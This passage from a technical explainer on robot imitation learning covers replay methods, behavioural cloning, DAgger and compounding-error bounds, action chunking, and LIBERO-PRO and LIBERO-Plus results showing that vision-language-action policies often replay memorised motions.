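where d is the distance between the object's actual position and orientation and those in the video at that moment, and α sets how quickly the reward falls off. The other was the position of the hand just before it touched the object, which gave the robot a sensible place to start practising. Everything in between it had to work out by trial and error, over roughly a year of simulated experience that took between 5 and 24 hours to compute. The simulator sometimes pushed the object at random, so the policy had to learn to go after an object that had moved and to hold on to one it had grasped.

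Much as in Atkeson and Schaal's pendulum experiment, the demonstration defined how the object should move, and the robot worked out its own movements. Lum and colleagues' hardest task shows why this can matter. A plate lying flat on a table is too wide for the robot to grasp, so the robot first has to tip it up against a wall. The person in the video lifted the edge with the ring and little fingers. The robot has no little finger, so it tipped the plate up with its ring finger and then clamped it between its index and middle fingers.

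## Policies that choose actions from the observed state

Between a recording that ignores the cup and a policy that checks the cup at every step, there are several intermediate designs. They differ in what the robot observes and how often it looks again:

| Method | What the actions depend on | When the robot looks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed action sequence | The time step | Never |
| Replay relative to an object | The object's position and the time step | Once, before the motion |
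| Movement primitive | The goal, the arm's own position and the time step | Once for the goal, constantly for the arm |
| Policy with action chunks | Everything the sensors report | Every few steps, or every few seconds |
| Policy with single actions | Everything the sensors report | At every step |

A robot listed further down the table can react to more, but it usually needs more demonstrations. It can also fail in a way that a replayed recording cannot, because its mistakes change what it observes next.

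### Replay relative to a located object

The ASEA pallet program shifted a recorded grasp to wherever the gripper touched a part. With a depth camera, a robot can correct for an object's full position and orientation. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) used this method to teach one robot arm 1,000 household tasks from a single demonstration each. Recording the demonstrations took 17 hours, or about a minute per task.

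Their system, MT3, divides a task into two phases. During *alignment*, the gripper moves to a starting position next to the object, and the route doesn't matter. During *interaction*, it handles the object, and the exact motion does matter. The demonstrator records only the interaction. When someone asks for a task, the system does the following:

1. It finds the recordings of the same kind of action, and picks the one whose object is most similar in shape and position to the object in view.
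2. It estimates how far the object has moved and turned compared with the recording.
3. It moves the gripper to the corresponding starting position.
4. It replays the recorded gripper velocities without looking again.

The third step uses the formula

T_now = T_δ · T_demo

where T_demo is the gripper's position and orientation at the start of the recording, and T_δ is the movement that takes the object from its recorded position to its present one. Suppose a mug is 10 centimetres further left than in the recording and its handle has turned by 90 degrees. The gripper's starting position then also moves 10 centimetres left and swings a quarter turn around the mug. The system stores velocities relative to the gripper, so "forward" turns with it.

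The researchers compared this with behavioural cloning by testing all four combinations of replay and cloned policies across the two phases, as well as a single cloned policy trained on the whole motion. The comparison covered 12 tasks with familiar objects and eight with new ones, with one to 50 demonstrations per task. MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than any other method did with 50. Replay beat cloning even in the interaction phase, where the cloned policy kept observing the object and replay did not. *On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation* (2023) had already found that replay did better when both methods started with the gripper aligned.

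A cloned policy has to learn from a few examples how the right motion changes with the object's position, whereas MT3 calculates it, so the policy's weaker results don't show that observing the object is harmful. The single cloned policy improved fastest between 10 and 50 demonstrations, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake MT3 with enough data. It also improved when they spread the same 150 demonstrations over 50 tasks instead of 10, while MT3 got worse at the tasks it had seen. MT3 uses one recording at a time, so it can't use what several recordings have in common.

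In the test of all 1,000 tasks, MT3 succeeded in 78.25% of 2,000 attempts, and in 68% of 200 attempts at tasks with new objects. It succeeded more than 80% of the time at tasks that tolerate small errors, such as wiping, stirring and placing. Plugs and small keys were difficult because they need millimetre precision, and the robot couldn't correct its aim once the replay had started. Folding fabric often failed because the right movement depends on how the fabric responds.

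About two thirds of the failures came from the steps before the replay, when the system picked out the wrong part of the image, chose an unsuitable recording or misjudged the object's orientation. For example, it sometimes missed a kettle's spout and approached the kettle from the wrong side. Another 20% occurred in tasks where the robot was already holding something, because the object sat differently in the gripper than it had during the demonstration. Feedback during the motion might have corrected some of these errors. The tests included no obstacles in the arm's path, which a replay would have hit.

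### Movement primitives

MT3 moves a recording without changing its shape. A *dynamic movement primitive*, a method that Auke Ijspeert, Jun Nakanishi and Stefan Schaal introduced in 2002, can also stretch it. In simplified form, the arm's acceleration along one axis is

y″ = K(g − y) − D·y′ + (g − y_0)·f(t)

where y is the arm's position, y_0 its starting point and g the goal. The first two terms act like a spring and a damper that pull the arm to the goal, even if something pushes it on the way. The function f, which comes from a demonstration, gives the motion its shape and fades to zero by the end. If the goal moves from 25 to 35 centimetres away, a point that was 10 centimetres along the path is now 14 centimetres along it. The shape still runs on a clock, however, and nothing in the formula would steer the arm around a jug.

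### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning doesn't store a motion at all. It breaks the demonstrations up into pairs of observation and action, (o_1, a_1) to (o_N, a_N), and usually ignores their order. Ten recordings of the cup task with 80 steps each give N = 800 pairs. The policy π_θ is a function with adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. If actions are quantities like distances, training typically looks for the θ that minimises the average squared error:

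L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ‖π_θ(o_i) − a_i‖²

If the policy gives a probability to each possible action, the usual choice is the *log loss*:

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log π_θ(a_i | o_i)

A pair adds 0.11 to this sum if the policy gave the expert's action a 90% probability, and 4.6 if the probability was 1%. Neither formula measures whether the cup reaches the shelf.

A policy with fitted parameters can compute an action for a state that isn't in the recordings. Suppose the expert moved the gripper 1 centimetre to the right when it was 2 centimetres to the left of the cup, and 2 centimetres when it was 4 centimetres away. A table of recorded states has no entry for 3 centimetres, and a system like MT3 would copy one of the two recorded movements. A policy of the form a = θd, where d is the distance to the cup and a is the movement to the right, fits both recordings exactly with θ = 0.5. At 3 centimetres, it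 moves the gripper 1.5 centimetres.

That answer is sensible, but the data alone don't require it. A wavy curve through the same two points could give 0 at 3 centimetres and have the same loss. The policy's actions between recorded states therefore depend on the kind of function the designer chose and how training adjusts it. Even the sensible function can fail far from the recorded states. At 30 centimetres, it would command a 15-centimetre jump in a single step.

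Interpolation also goes wrong when the expert has two ways of doing something. Suppose a jug is in front of the gripper, and the expert steers 5 centimetres to the left of it in half the recordings and 5 to the right in the other half. Always going left has an average squared error of 50, while going straight ahead has an error of 25, so training to minimise squared error teaches the policy to drive into the jug. *Diffusion policies* avoid this by learning to generate actions with the same variety as the expert's, so they can go to one side instead of taking the average.

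### ALVINN

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes the first version of the Carnegie Mellon driving network, which chose a direction using a camera and a laser range finder. According to Waibel's lecture slides on *ALVINN*, a program generated the training images of roads, which resembled the situations the network was likely to meet, including visual noise.

Pomerleau later replaced these with a human driver. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), he reports that the network learned in under five minutes by watching someone drive the project's converted Chevrolet van. It then drove on paved and unpaved roads, with one lane or several, at up to 20 miles per hour.

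A competent driver keeps the van in the middle of the lane, so the recording has almost no views from the edge of the road and no examples of how to get back. For ALVINN's training, software created the missing examples by shifting each camera image to show the road from an off-centre position and pairing it with a steering direction that would bring the van back. For example, if the shifted image shows the road from one metre too far left, and the van should return to the middle of the lane 20 metres ahead, the correct direction is about three degrees to the right.

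Dreczkowski and colleagues did much the same for their cloned policies. They shifted the recorded gripper positions by up to 0.9 centimetres and five degrees and changed the actions to match. This method only works if the designer can calculate the right correction, which is easy for a van in a lane or a gripper near a cup, but nobody has a formula for correcting mistakes in a half-folded shirt.

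### Small errors and unfamiliar states

ALVINN's artificial views address covariate shift, the main weakness of behavioural cloning. Supervised learning normally assumes that the examples seen in training come from the same source as those met in use. A policy can break this assumption because its actions affect what it observes next. If the cup policy drifts 2 centimetres off a path that the expert always kept to within 1, it has to act in a state it never saw in training. Its next error is likely to be larger, taking it further from the path.

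Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The policy's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

εT²

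For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10, out of a possible total of 100. A policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time on the expert's own states could therefore lose a tenth of the possible total. Doubling the length of the task raises the bound to 40 out of 200.

The square comes from multiplying the chance of a mistake by its worst possible consequences. Over 100 steps, the chances of disagreement add up to εT = 0.1, so at most one attempt in ten goes wrong. In the worst case, the policy never recovers and incurs the full loss at each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most 100. The expected loss reaches the bound of 10 only if all the mistakes come at the first step. If they are spread evenly, a mistake comes halfway through on average, and the expected loss is about 5.

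This is an upper bound on the loss. The loss would be far lower in a task where the arm drifts back to its path after each error, but in some problems it does grow with the square of the task's length.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting examples in the states that the learner itself reaches. Their method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

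1. Record the expert and train a first policy by behavioural cloning.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits. The expert may take over for some of the steps, which helps while the policy is still poor.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and at the end keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

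If the cup policy drifts 2 centimetres off course in one round, the next round's data contain the expert's correction for exactly that position. With enough rounds, the excess cost is at most about

uεT

plus a term that doesn't grow with T. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover at once, u is about 1. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the main term is then 0.1 instead of 10. When a single mistake breaks the cup, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

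The comparison between 10 and 0.1 also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε means something different in each formula. In DAgger's formula, ε is the error over all the states that the successive policies visited. Being right 99.9% of the time is harder over that wider range of states.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A linear controller set the steering five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Behavioural cloning didn't improve with more laps from the human expert because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did.

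In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the data had no example of what to do right next to one. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but they learned how to get out from the next round of data.

The expert in the Mario test was a planning program, which can easily compute its action in any state. This is much harder for people, who may have to judge the right steering angle for a car that isn't responding to them. The robot also has to actually make its mistakes before anyone can correct them.

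Zhang and colleagues studied a way to get similar data with less effort. They add random noise to the expert's commands before the robot receives them, but record the commands the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the recordings show how the expert gets back, and nobody has to label the policy's mistakes later. Some recordings must be made without noise, because the noise also shifts the average path away from the expert's usual one. On two simulated running tasks, this method did about as well as DAgger or better.

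### How fast errors really grow

Ross and Bagnell's bound made behavioural cloning look fundamentally worse than DAgger for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the difference is smaller than people had thought. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and one of the policies that training can choose from matches the expert exactly. With log loss, the cloned policy's expected total reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

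8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of recordings and |Π| is the number of policies to choose from. With R = 1, a million policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 recordings guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1. This is true whether the task has ten steps or 10,000, because T isn't in the formula.

The older bound is correct, but ε doesn't show how mistakes are spread across attempts. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the policy might make one mistake in each of 10% of its attempts, or 100 mistakes in each of 0.1% of them. The first could reduce the average reward by up to 10, and the second by at most 0.1. Foster and colleagues therefore count attempts with any mistake. The expert and the policy visit the same states until they first disagree, so the count is the same whichever one is in control. Training with log loss on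 whole recordings keeps the share of attempts with mistakes low, and each one can reduce the reward by no more than R.

If every step can earn a point, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task, not its square. This result requires the policy to use the same rule, or at least the same parameters, throughout the task. If the policy has a separate rule for each step, |Π| grows very quickly with T and the loss is again quadratic in T. The loss can also be quadratic when the expert acts partly at random. DAgger can do better on particular problems, but no method does better on all of them.

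In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the gap between expert and imitator didn't grow with the length of the task. It did grow in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, probably because longer sequences need a more complicated policy.

These guarantees depend on the policy matching the expert's action exactly, which is realistic for a joystick button but not for a distance. If the expert moves the gripper 1 centimetre and the policy moves it 1.003, that counts as a mistake. ε is therefore close to 1 for almost any robot arm, and the bounds are useless. Performance then depends on how the policy responds to the small deviations it causes.

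Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these deviations can grow exponentially, even when the robot's physics shrinks errors by itself and the expert is smooth and consistent.

The earlier error model, e_{t+1} = (a − bk)·e_t, illustrates this in simplified form. Suppose two arms both have a = 0.8, so their errors shrink even without correction. They are identical except that the same command pushes one to the left (b = 1) and the other to the right (b = −1). Each arm's expert uses the correct gain, k = 0.3 or k = −0.3, and halves the error at every step. But the experts rarely stray from their path, so their recordings contain almost no information about how they correct errors. A learner that guesses k = 0.3 for the second arm multiplies the error by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 at every step, so its errors grow as fast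 as the falling broom's.

In this example, the learner could avoid the risk by making no corrections. The proof instead uses a pair of systems where that isn't possible, because doing nothing would clearly differ from what the expert did in the recordings.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a difficult system of this type. Errors grew badly under plain behavioural cloning with squared error. A diffusion policy did better, and executing four or eight actions at a time improved the results further. Sending no commands caused larger errors at first but did better than every learned policy in the long run.

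The researchers built this worst case on purpose. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, but its errors didn't grow with time. Plain cloning is also safe if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of states. But when the physics itself makes errors grow, as with the balanced broom, in some cases no method can avoid exponential growth using only recordings of the expert.

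### Action chunks

Executing several actions per observation is a partial return to the fixed sequence. At time t, the policy predicts a chunk of ℓ actions:

(a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+ℓ−1}) = π(o_t)

The robot carries out the first m actions in the sequence the policy chose without using any new observation, then observes again. With m = 1, it observes at every step. If m is the length of the whole task, the policy chooses the entire sequence from the first observation, and the robot carries it out without using any later ones.

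Chunks became popular through ACT, a system for two-armed robots that Tony Zhao and colleagues presented in 2023. In simulation, average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100 actions, then fell slightly with longer chunks. The robot took 50 actions a second, so at the best setting it acted for two seconds at a time without using new observations.

Part of the explanation at the time was that people's demonstrations depend on more than the current observation. If someone pauses for a second before grasping a cup, the image doesn't show how long they have already paused. A policy that chooses one action at a time may therefore stay still indefinitely, whereas one that predicts a chunk of actions can include both the pause and the grasp.

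Zhang and colleagues showed that chunks can also help when the policy observes the full state and there are no pauses. The learner with the wrong gain illustrates why. At the start of a chunk it observes an error e and expects its corrections to halve the error at every step, so it plans corrections of 0.3e, 0.15e, 0.075e and so on. These all push the wrong way, but they shrink, and the arm's own stability reduces the error. A policy that observes the state at every step sees that the error has grown, so it pushes harder in the wrong direction.

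For this example, a chunk of m actions multiplies the error by 2 × 0.8^m − 0.5^m. An error of 1 millimetre then develops as follows:

| Actions executed per look | Error after 48 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97 mm |
| 2 | 2 mm |
| 3 | 0.2 mm |
| 4 | 0.04 mm |
| 8 | 0.001 mm |

In the general theorem, too, if the physics shrinks errors and the chunks are long enough, the total error stays within a constant multiple of the error on the expert's own states, however long the task is. The required length is usually short, and much longer chunks add little benefit. The robot also has to execute the chunk before observing the state again, so a policy that predicts eight actions but is used for only one per observation still belongs in the top row of the table. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, with 100 recordings and full information about the state, success depended strongly on how many actions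 the robot executed per observation, and much less on how many the policy predicted.

However, in Goyal's measurements on simulated arms, errors seldom shrank by themselves, and they grew fastest when the task was to hang up a tool. The theorem's condition may therefore not hold in this kind of task, where chunks helped so much.

Chunks can slow the growth of errors even when they can't stop it. If we change a from 0.8 to 1.01 in the example, the wrong gain multiplies an error by more than 400,000 in 48 steps with single actions, but only by about 86 with chunks of eight. The model isn't realistic for errors that large, but the difference suggests that chunks can be useful without perfectly stable physics. Pauses in human demonstrations may also explain some of the benefit of chunks in practice.

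Executing actions in chunks makes the robot slower to react. Within a chunk it can't adjust to changes, a weakness it shares with early factory robots. Suppose someone drags the cup sideways at 10 centimetres a second just after the robot has looked. If the chunk lasts 1.6 seconds, the cup will have moved 16 centimetres before the robot looks again, but the gripper has only 1 centimetre of margin. To stay within that margin, the robot would have to look at least ten times a second.

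### Looking again before the chunk ends

A robot that executes actions in chunks can still use new observations before a chunk ends. ACT has an option to predict a new chunk at every step and average all the predictions for the current step. This makes the motion smoother and brings in new information gradually, although an average of two different plans can be worse than either.

Robots now commonly compute the next chunk while running the current one, so the arm doesn't have to stop and wait. *VeloLoop* (Adith, 2026) does this with a small vision-language-action model that puts blocks into a box. Each chunk contains 48 joint positions, which last 1.6 seconds at 30 steps a second. When 16 steps remain, the robot takes a new observation and requests another chunk. Computing it takes about 35 milliseconds, or roughly one step, and the robot skips the part of the new chunk that is already out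 of date. The robot therefore takes a new observation about once every 1.1 seconds.

Skipping the end of a chunk loses little because predictions get worse towards the end. On recordings held out of training, the model was off by an average of 2.0 degrees per joint over the first eight steps and 4.1 degrees over the last 16.

During one uninterrupted session of 11 minutes, the arm tried to grasp a block 25 times, held it 17 times and placed it at the box 14 times. After a miss, it went back for the block without help. The session tested one instruction on one robot and did not compare the approach with other methods, so it shows only that the approach can work.

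Switching chunks in mid-motion can make the arm jerk or hit something. For example, the old chunk might take the gripper to the left of a jug and the new one to the right. Real-time chunking, which Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, deals with this by treating as fixed the actions that will run while the model computes the new chunk. The model then generates the rest of the chunk to continue smoothly from them.

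According to Zhang and colleagues' theory, the robot also shouldn't look too often. If it replans at every step, it reacts quickly to a moving cup, but it is again choosing single actions, and the errors from a wrong correction can compound. The best interval between looks depends on how quickly the scene changes and how good the policy's corrections are, so a designer usually has to find it by testing.

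## Learned policies that still reproduce memorised motions

A policy can receive an image of the cup at every step and still ignore where the cup is. Suppose an expert always moves the gripper a tenth of the remaining distance to the cup:

a = 0.1(c − x)

where c is the cup's position and x is the gripper's. If the cup stood at 25 centimetres in every recording, the rule

a = 0.1(25 − x)

fits the recordings equally well, so behavioural cloning has no reason to prefer one rule to the other. The rule with 25 built in is not a fixed action sequence, because it brings the arm back on course after a bump. But if someone moves the cup to 15 centimetres, the gripper still goes to 25. Small variations in the recordings don't help much. If the cup's position had varied by a centimetre either way, ignoring it would change each command by at most a millimetre.

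To find out whether a policy uses the cup's position, a tester can move the cup, keep everything else the same, and see whether the actions change. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, turn this test into a score. For a movement in one direction, the main part of it is

S = (change in the policy's action) / (change that the new state requires)

A policy that follows the cup exactly has S = 1, and one that always goes to 25 centimetres has S = 0. A policy could also react to changes that don't matter, such as a toy at the far end of the table. The score therefore includes R, the size of the policy's reaction to such changes, relative to the size of the correct action. It combines them as

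2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

With S = 0.6 and R = 0.2, this gives 0.69. A policy that ignores its camera never reacts to the toy, but it still scores zero because S is zero.

### LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, is the most widely used test of vision-language-action models. It has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and researchers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each. The tests use the same objects and instructions as the demonstrations. The objects' positions vary, but *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the differences as "almost invisible to the human eye".

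Their benchmark, which they released in October 2025 and later revised, changes one aspect of each task at a time. They tested OpenVLA, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task. These are the success rates averaged over the four suites:

| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard LIBERO) | 97% | 92% | 97% |
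| Look of the objects | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| Positions of the objects | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| The task itself | 0% | 0% | 1% |

A robot that replayed its training motions would do well on the tests in the first three rows, because the objects are where they were in the demonstrations. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) points out that OpenVLA scores 0.52 overall on the benchmark's leaderboard, although it solves none of the tests in which the positions or the task change.

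π0.5 did best on the suite called "goal", where it succeeded 38% of the time after the objects moved. That average is misleading, because π0.5 succeeded at least 88% of the time on four of the ten tasks and never on the other six. *RHO* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the "object" suite, where π0.5 always delivered the barbecue sauce to the basket but almost never managed most of the other groceries. A model with a general ability to find moved objects would not be expected to fail so completely on particular ones.

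An arm can fail after a change of position without repeating an old motion, so Zhou and colleagues also looked at the paths the arm took. They replaced the target object with an unrelated one, moved it, removed it, or replaced the instruction with nonsense. The arm followed nearly the same path in all four cases, reaching for the object even when it was no longer there. When a can of alphabet soup stood in place of the salad dressing, the arm picked up the soup. These examples come from a few tasks, not the whole benchmark, but they are better evidence of memorised motion than the zeros in the table.

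The bottom row of the table needs more caution because, according to Singh and Kanjilal, the results for changed tasks depend on which stored instruction the evaluator gives the policy. In an independent re-test that used the instruction in the new task's own file, π0.5 scored 26% instead of 1%.

### LIBERO-Plus and its higher scores

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, also altered LIBERO's tasks, but in seven ways: the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the instruction, the lighting, the background and the quality of the image. Their benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks. Some models do much better on it than LIBERO-PRO would suggest:

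| | Standard LIBERO | New camera view | New arm start | New layout | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94% | 14% | 6% | 69% | 54% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 56% | 32% | 74% | 70% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 72% | 77% | 86% | 85% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA with a second camera on the wrist. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the figures for π0.5 from a 2026 comparison. The exact overall score for π0.5 is 84.6%. Other recent models score similarly without training on the altered tasks. *ABot-M0* (2026) reports 80.5%, and *E0.5* (2026) reports 88.8%.

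π0.5 succeeds 86% of the time with a new layout in LIBERO-Plus but 21% with new positions in LIBERO-PRO, probably mainly because the benchmarks change the scene in different ways. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) explains that LIBERO-PRO swaps the locations of objects, while LIBERO-Plus shifts the target and adds distracting objects. After a swap, an arm that goes to the old place reaches the wrong object. After a small shift, the old motion may still work. With the cup, for example, a shift of 8 millimetres is within the gripper's margin of 1 centimetre.

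Many of the LIBERO-Plus layout tasks only add other objects and leave the target where it was. The layout score combines these with tasks that move the target, which obscures how different the effects are. When Fei and colleagues separated the two kinds of change, the added objects hardly affected several models, including π0, but success dropped significantly when the target moved.

The overall score is even less informative, because only 1,525 of the 10,030 tasks change the layout. A model could fail all of these and still score 85%. π0.5 did not fail them, but we couldn't have known that from its overall score.

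Fei and colleagues also removed tasks that all or most of their models could solve. Removing these tasks made LIBERO-Plus harder, so it can't explain the higher scores. But the two comparisons may have used different versions of π0.5. Nobody has published a test of one version that separates the effects of exchanging objects, shifting them and adding new ones.

An average over different changes can also make two quite different models look similar. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) compares π0.5 with a newer model trained only on LIBERO. Over four of LIBERO-PRO's changes, π0.5 succeeds 53% of the time on average and the newer model 62%. But when the objects move, the newer model succeeds 57% of the time and π0.5 only 21%. When only the objects' appearance or the instruction's wording changes, the newer model does much worse than π0.5.

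### Training scenes that are too similar

The most basic explanation is that the demonstrations don't require the policy to look for the object. The standard LIBERO test doesn't require it either, because its starts are so similar to the training starts. Zhou and colleagues express this similarity as a limit on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of starts. If this distance is at most 0.02, a policy's success rate can differ by at most two percentage points between training and test starts. A policy that had memorised what to do from the training starts would therefore do almost as well on the test.

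A very small network can also do well on LIBERO tasks in unchanged scenes and still fail when the scenes are altered. *MINERVA* (2026) describes a policy with about one million parameters that received a number for each distinct instruction instead of the words. It succeeded 94.6% of the time on 89 LIBERO tasks, but when the lighting changed, none of the versions tested succeeded more than 6.5% of the time.

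Instructions can be redundant in the same way. If each training scene always comes with the same goal, the policy can infer the goal from the picture. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by restoring the same starting scene several times and naming a different object each time. The ten trained policies in its count followed every instruction in 3.9% of 1,000 scenes. Choosing objects without regard to the instruction would have achieved 16%. The policies did worse because they tended to prefer the same object whatever the instruction was. An agent built on GPT-6 followed every instruction in 88% of the scenes, so the requests were not impossibly hard.

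### Copying the previous action

Sometimes a policy can predict the next action in a recording more easily from the previous action than from the position of the cup. In the cup recording, the action changes at only five points, so a policy that always repeats the previous action agrees with the expert on 74 of the 79 steps after the first, or 94%. But if it had to act on its own, it would move forward forever and never grasp anything.

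This is the *copycat problem*, which Chuan Wen and colleagues studied in 2020. Zare and colleagues explain that it arises when the expert's actions are highly correlated over time. It can occur even when a policy isn't given a list of past actions, because the policy can infer its last movement from two successive images or from its joint speeds. To address this, Wen and colleagues trained the network to form a description of the recent past that kept the information needed for the next action but didn't let another network recover the previous one.

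The copycat problem is one kind of *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. Suppose the gripper has a small lamp that lights up when its fingers are closed. In every successful recording, the lamp is on when the arm rises, so "go up when the lamp is on" fits the data as well as "go up when the cup is in the grip". If the fingers close on nothing, a policy that learned the lamp rule still raises the arm. More successful recordings would not help, because in those too the lamp would be on and the cup in the grip when the arm rises.

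Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described causal confusion in imitation learning in 2019 and proposed a way to choose between such explanations. They train policies that depend on different possible causes, then ask the expert about selected situations, or try the policies out, to find which causes are right. For the gripper, one empty grasp would be enough to tell them apart.

### Relying on the arm's own position

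Joint angles can give away the next action as well. If the demonstrations of a task are nearly identical, the arm passes through the same positions in the same order each time. Its joint angles then work like a clock: an arm that has moved ten centimetres forward must be at about step 10, so the policy can produce the action for step 10 without looking at the cup. The 2025 study *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* raises this possibility. (*Proprioceptive* readings are a robot's measurements of its own body.)

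LIBERO-Plus offers some indirect evidence. When Fei and colleagues changed the arm's starting angles but not the objects, π0's success rate fell from 94% to 7%. We would expect this drop if π0 uses the joint readings it receives to track how far it is through a memorised motion.

Joint readings may make the problem worse, but they can't be the whole cause. A new starting position also changes what the wrist camera sees, and covariate shift alone could lower the success rate. NORA, another model in the comparison, receives only one image and an instruction, with no joint readings, and its success rate still fell from 88% to 41%.

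### Coordinates inside the network

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, looked for memorised motions inside the networks using a technique called *activation injection*. They recorded a policy's activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network, while it performed task A. They then ran the same policy in a different scene with the instruction for task B, and replaced its activations with the recorded ones at every step.

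The arm should look for the soup in the new scene if the recorded activations meant something like "pick up the soup", but repeat the old path if they meant "go to this point". With the recorded activations injected, π0.5 followed the path of task A in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated attempts and completed task B in only 2.6%. Injecting random numbers of the same overall size did not have this effect.

The team repeated the experiment on a real arm, which had learned to put a soft toy in a bowl and to stack blocks. With injected activations, it did the other task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Without them, it never did. The team then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on air or on whatever block was there.

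Grant and colleagues conclude that the network stores "coordinate-bound" motor programs, and that this explains the failures in LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. They injected the activations into late layers, close to where the network produces its actions. Even a policy that locates the object perfectly with its camera has to convert what it sees into a target position for the arm. Injecting those late activations would then send the arm to the old position, even though the policy had originally used the camera to find it.

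The control condition suggests this concern is real. When the team moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres and injected nothing, the arm went to the object's new position, so π0.5 did use the camera on that task, at least for a shift of that size. The experiments show that a late part of the network works with positions in space rather than the object's identity, but they don't show that the positions normally come from memory.

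The effect also varied between models. Two other policies, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, followed the injected path only 52% and 57% of the time. GR00T's figure dropped to 7% when the team compared the hand's speed and direction instead of the full commands. The real-arm experiment covered only π0.5 and one pair of tasks.

The study's evidence on instructions is easier to interpret. A simple classifier applied to the networks' activations identified which kind of instruction a policy had received with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the team told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. Information about the instruction had clearly reached the network but had little influence on the action.

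### Varying the training data

If a policy ignores the cup because the cup never moved in its training demonstrations, the obvious remedy is to vary the cup's position. Singh and Kanjilal did this on a large scale by altering LIBERO's demonstrations in simulation. They cut each demonstration into phases, such as approaching or grasping an object, and shifted each phase to match the object's new position, much as MT3 shifts a recording. They kept only the motions that still completed the task, which left more than 130,000 for training.

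RageVLA averages 55% on LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects or changed tasks, while none of the six earlier models in the comparison averages more than 11%. Its score over the whole benchmark is 0.72, compared with 0.53 for π0.5. RageVLA also has a separate component that gives it a list of the objects and their positions, so these results don't isolate the effect of the data.

Singh and Kanjilal used that list to test directly whether a policy uses the state. They shuffled the positions in the list but left the camera images correct. Success on one suite fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy's actions do depend on the listed object positions.

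Training on varied data mostly helps a policy handle the kinds of variation in that data. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 altered demonstrations, which raised its score on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 56% to 93% with new camera views, but only from 22% to 30% with new starting positions for the arm, which the extra data did not include.

### Removing inputs and adding perturbations

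A designer can also remove the input that makes the shortcut possible. A policy without joint readings can't use them as a clock, but it may also need the removed input to do its task. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a real robot, π0.5 often reached for an irrelevant object that someone held near the wrist camera. Removing the camera reduced these mistakes from 68% to 12%, but also made the robot much worse at the task.

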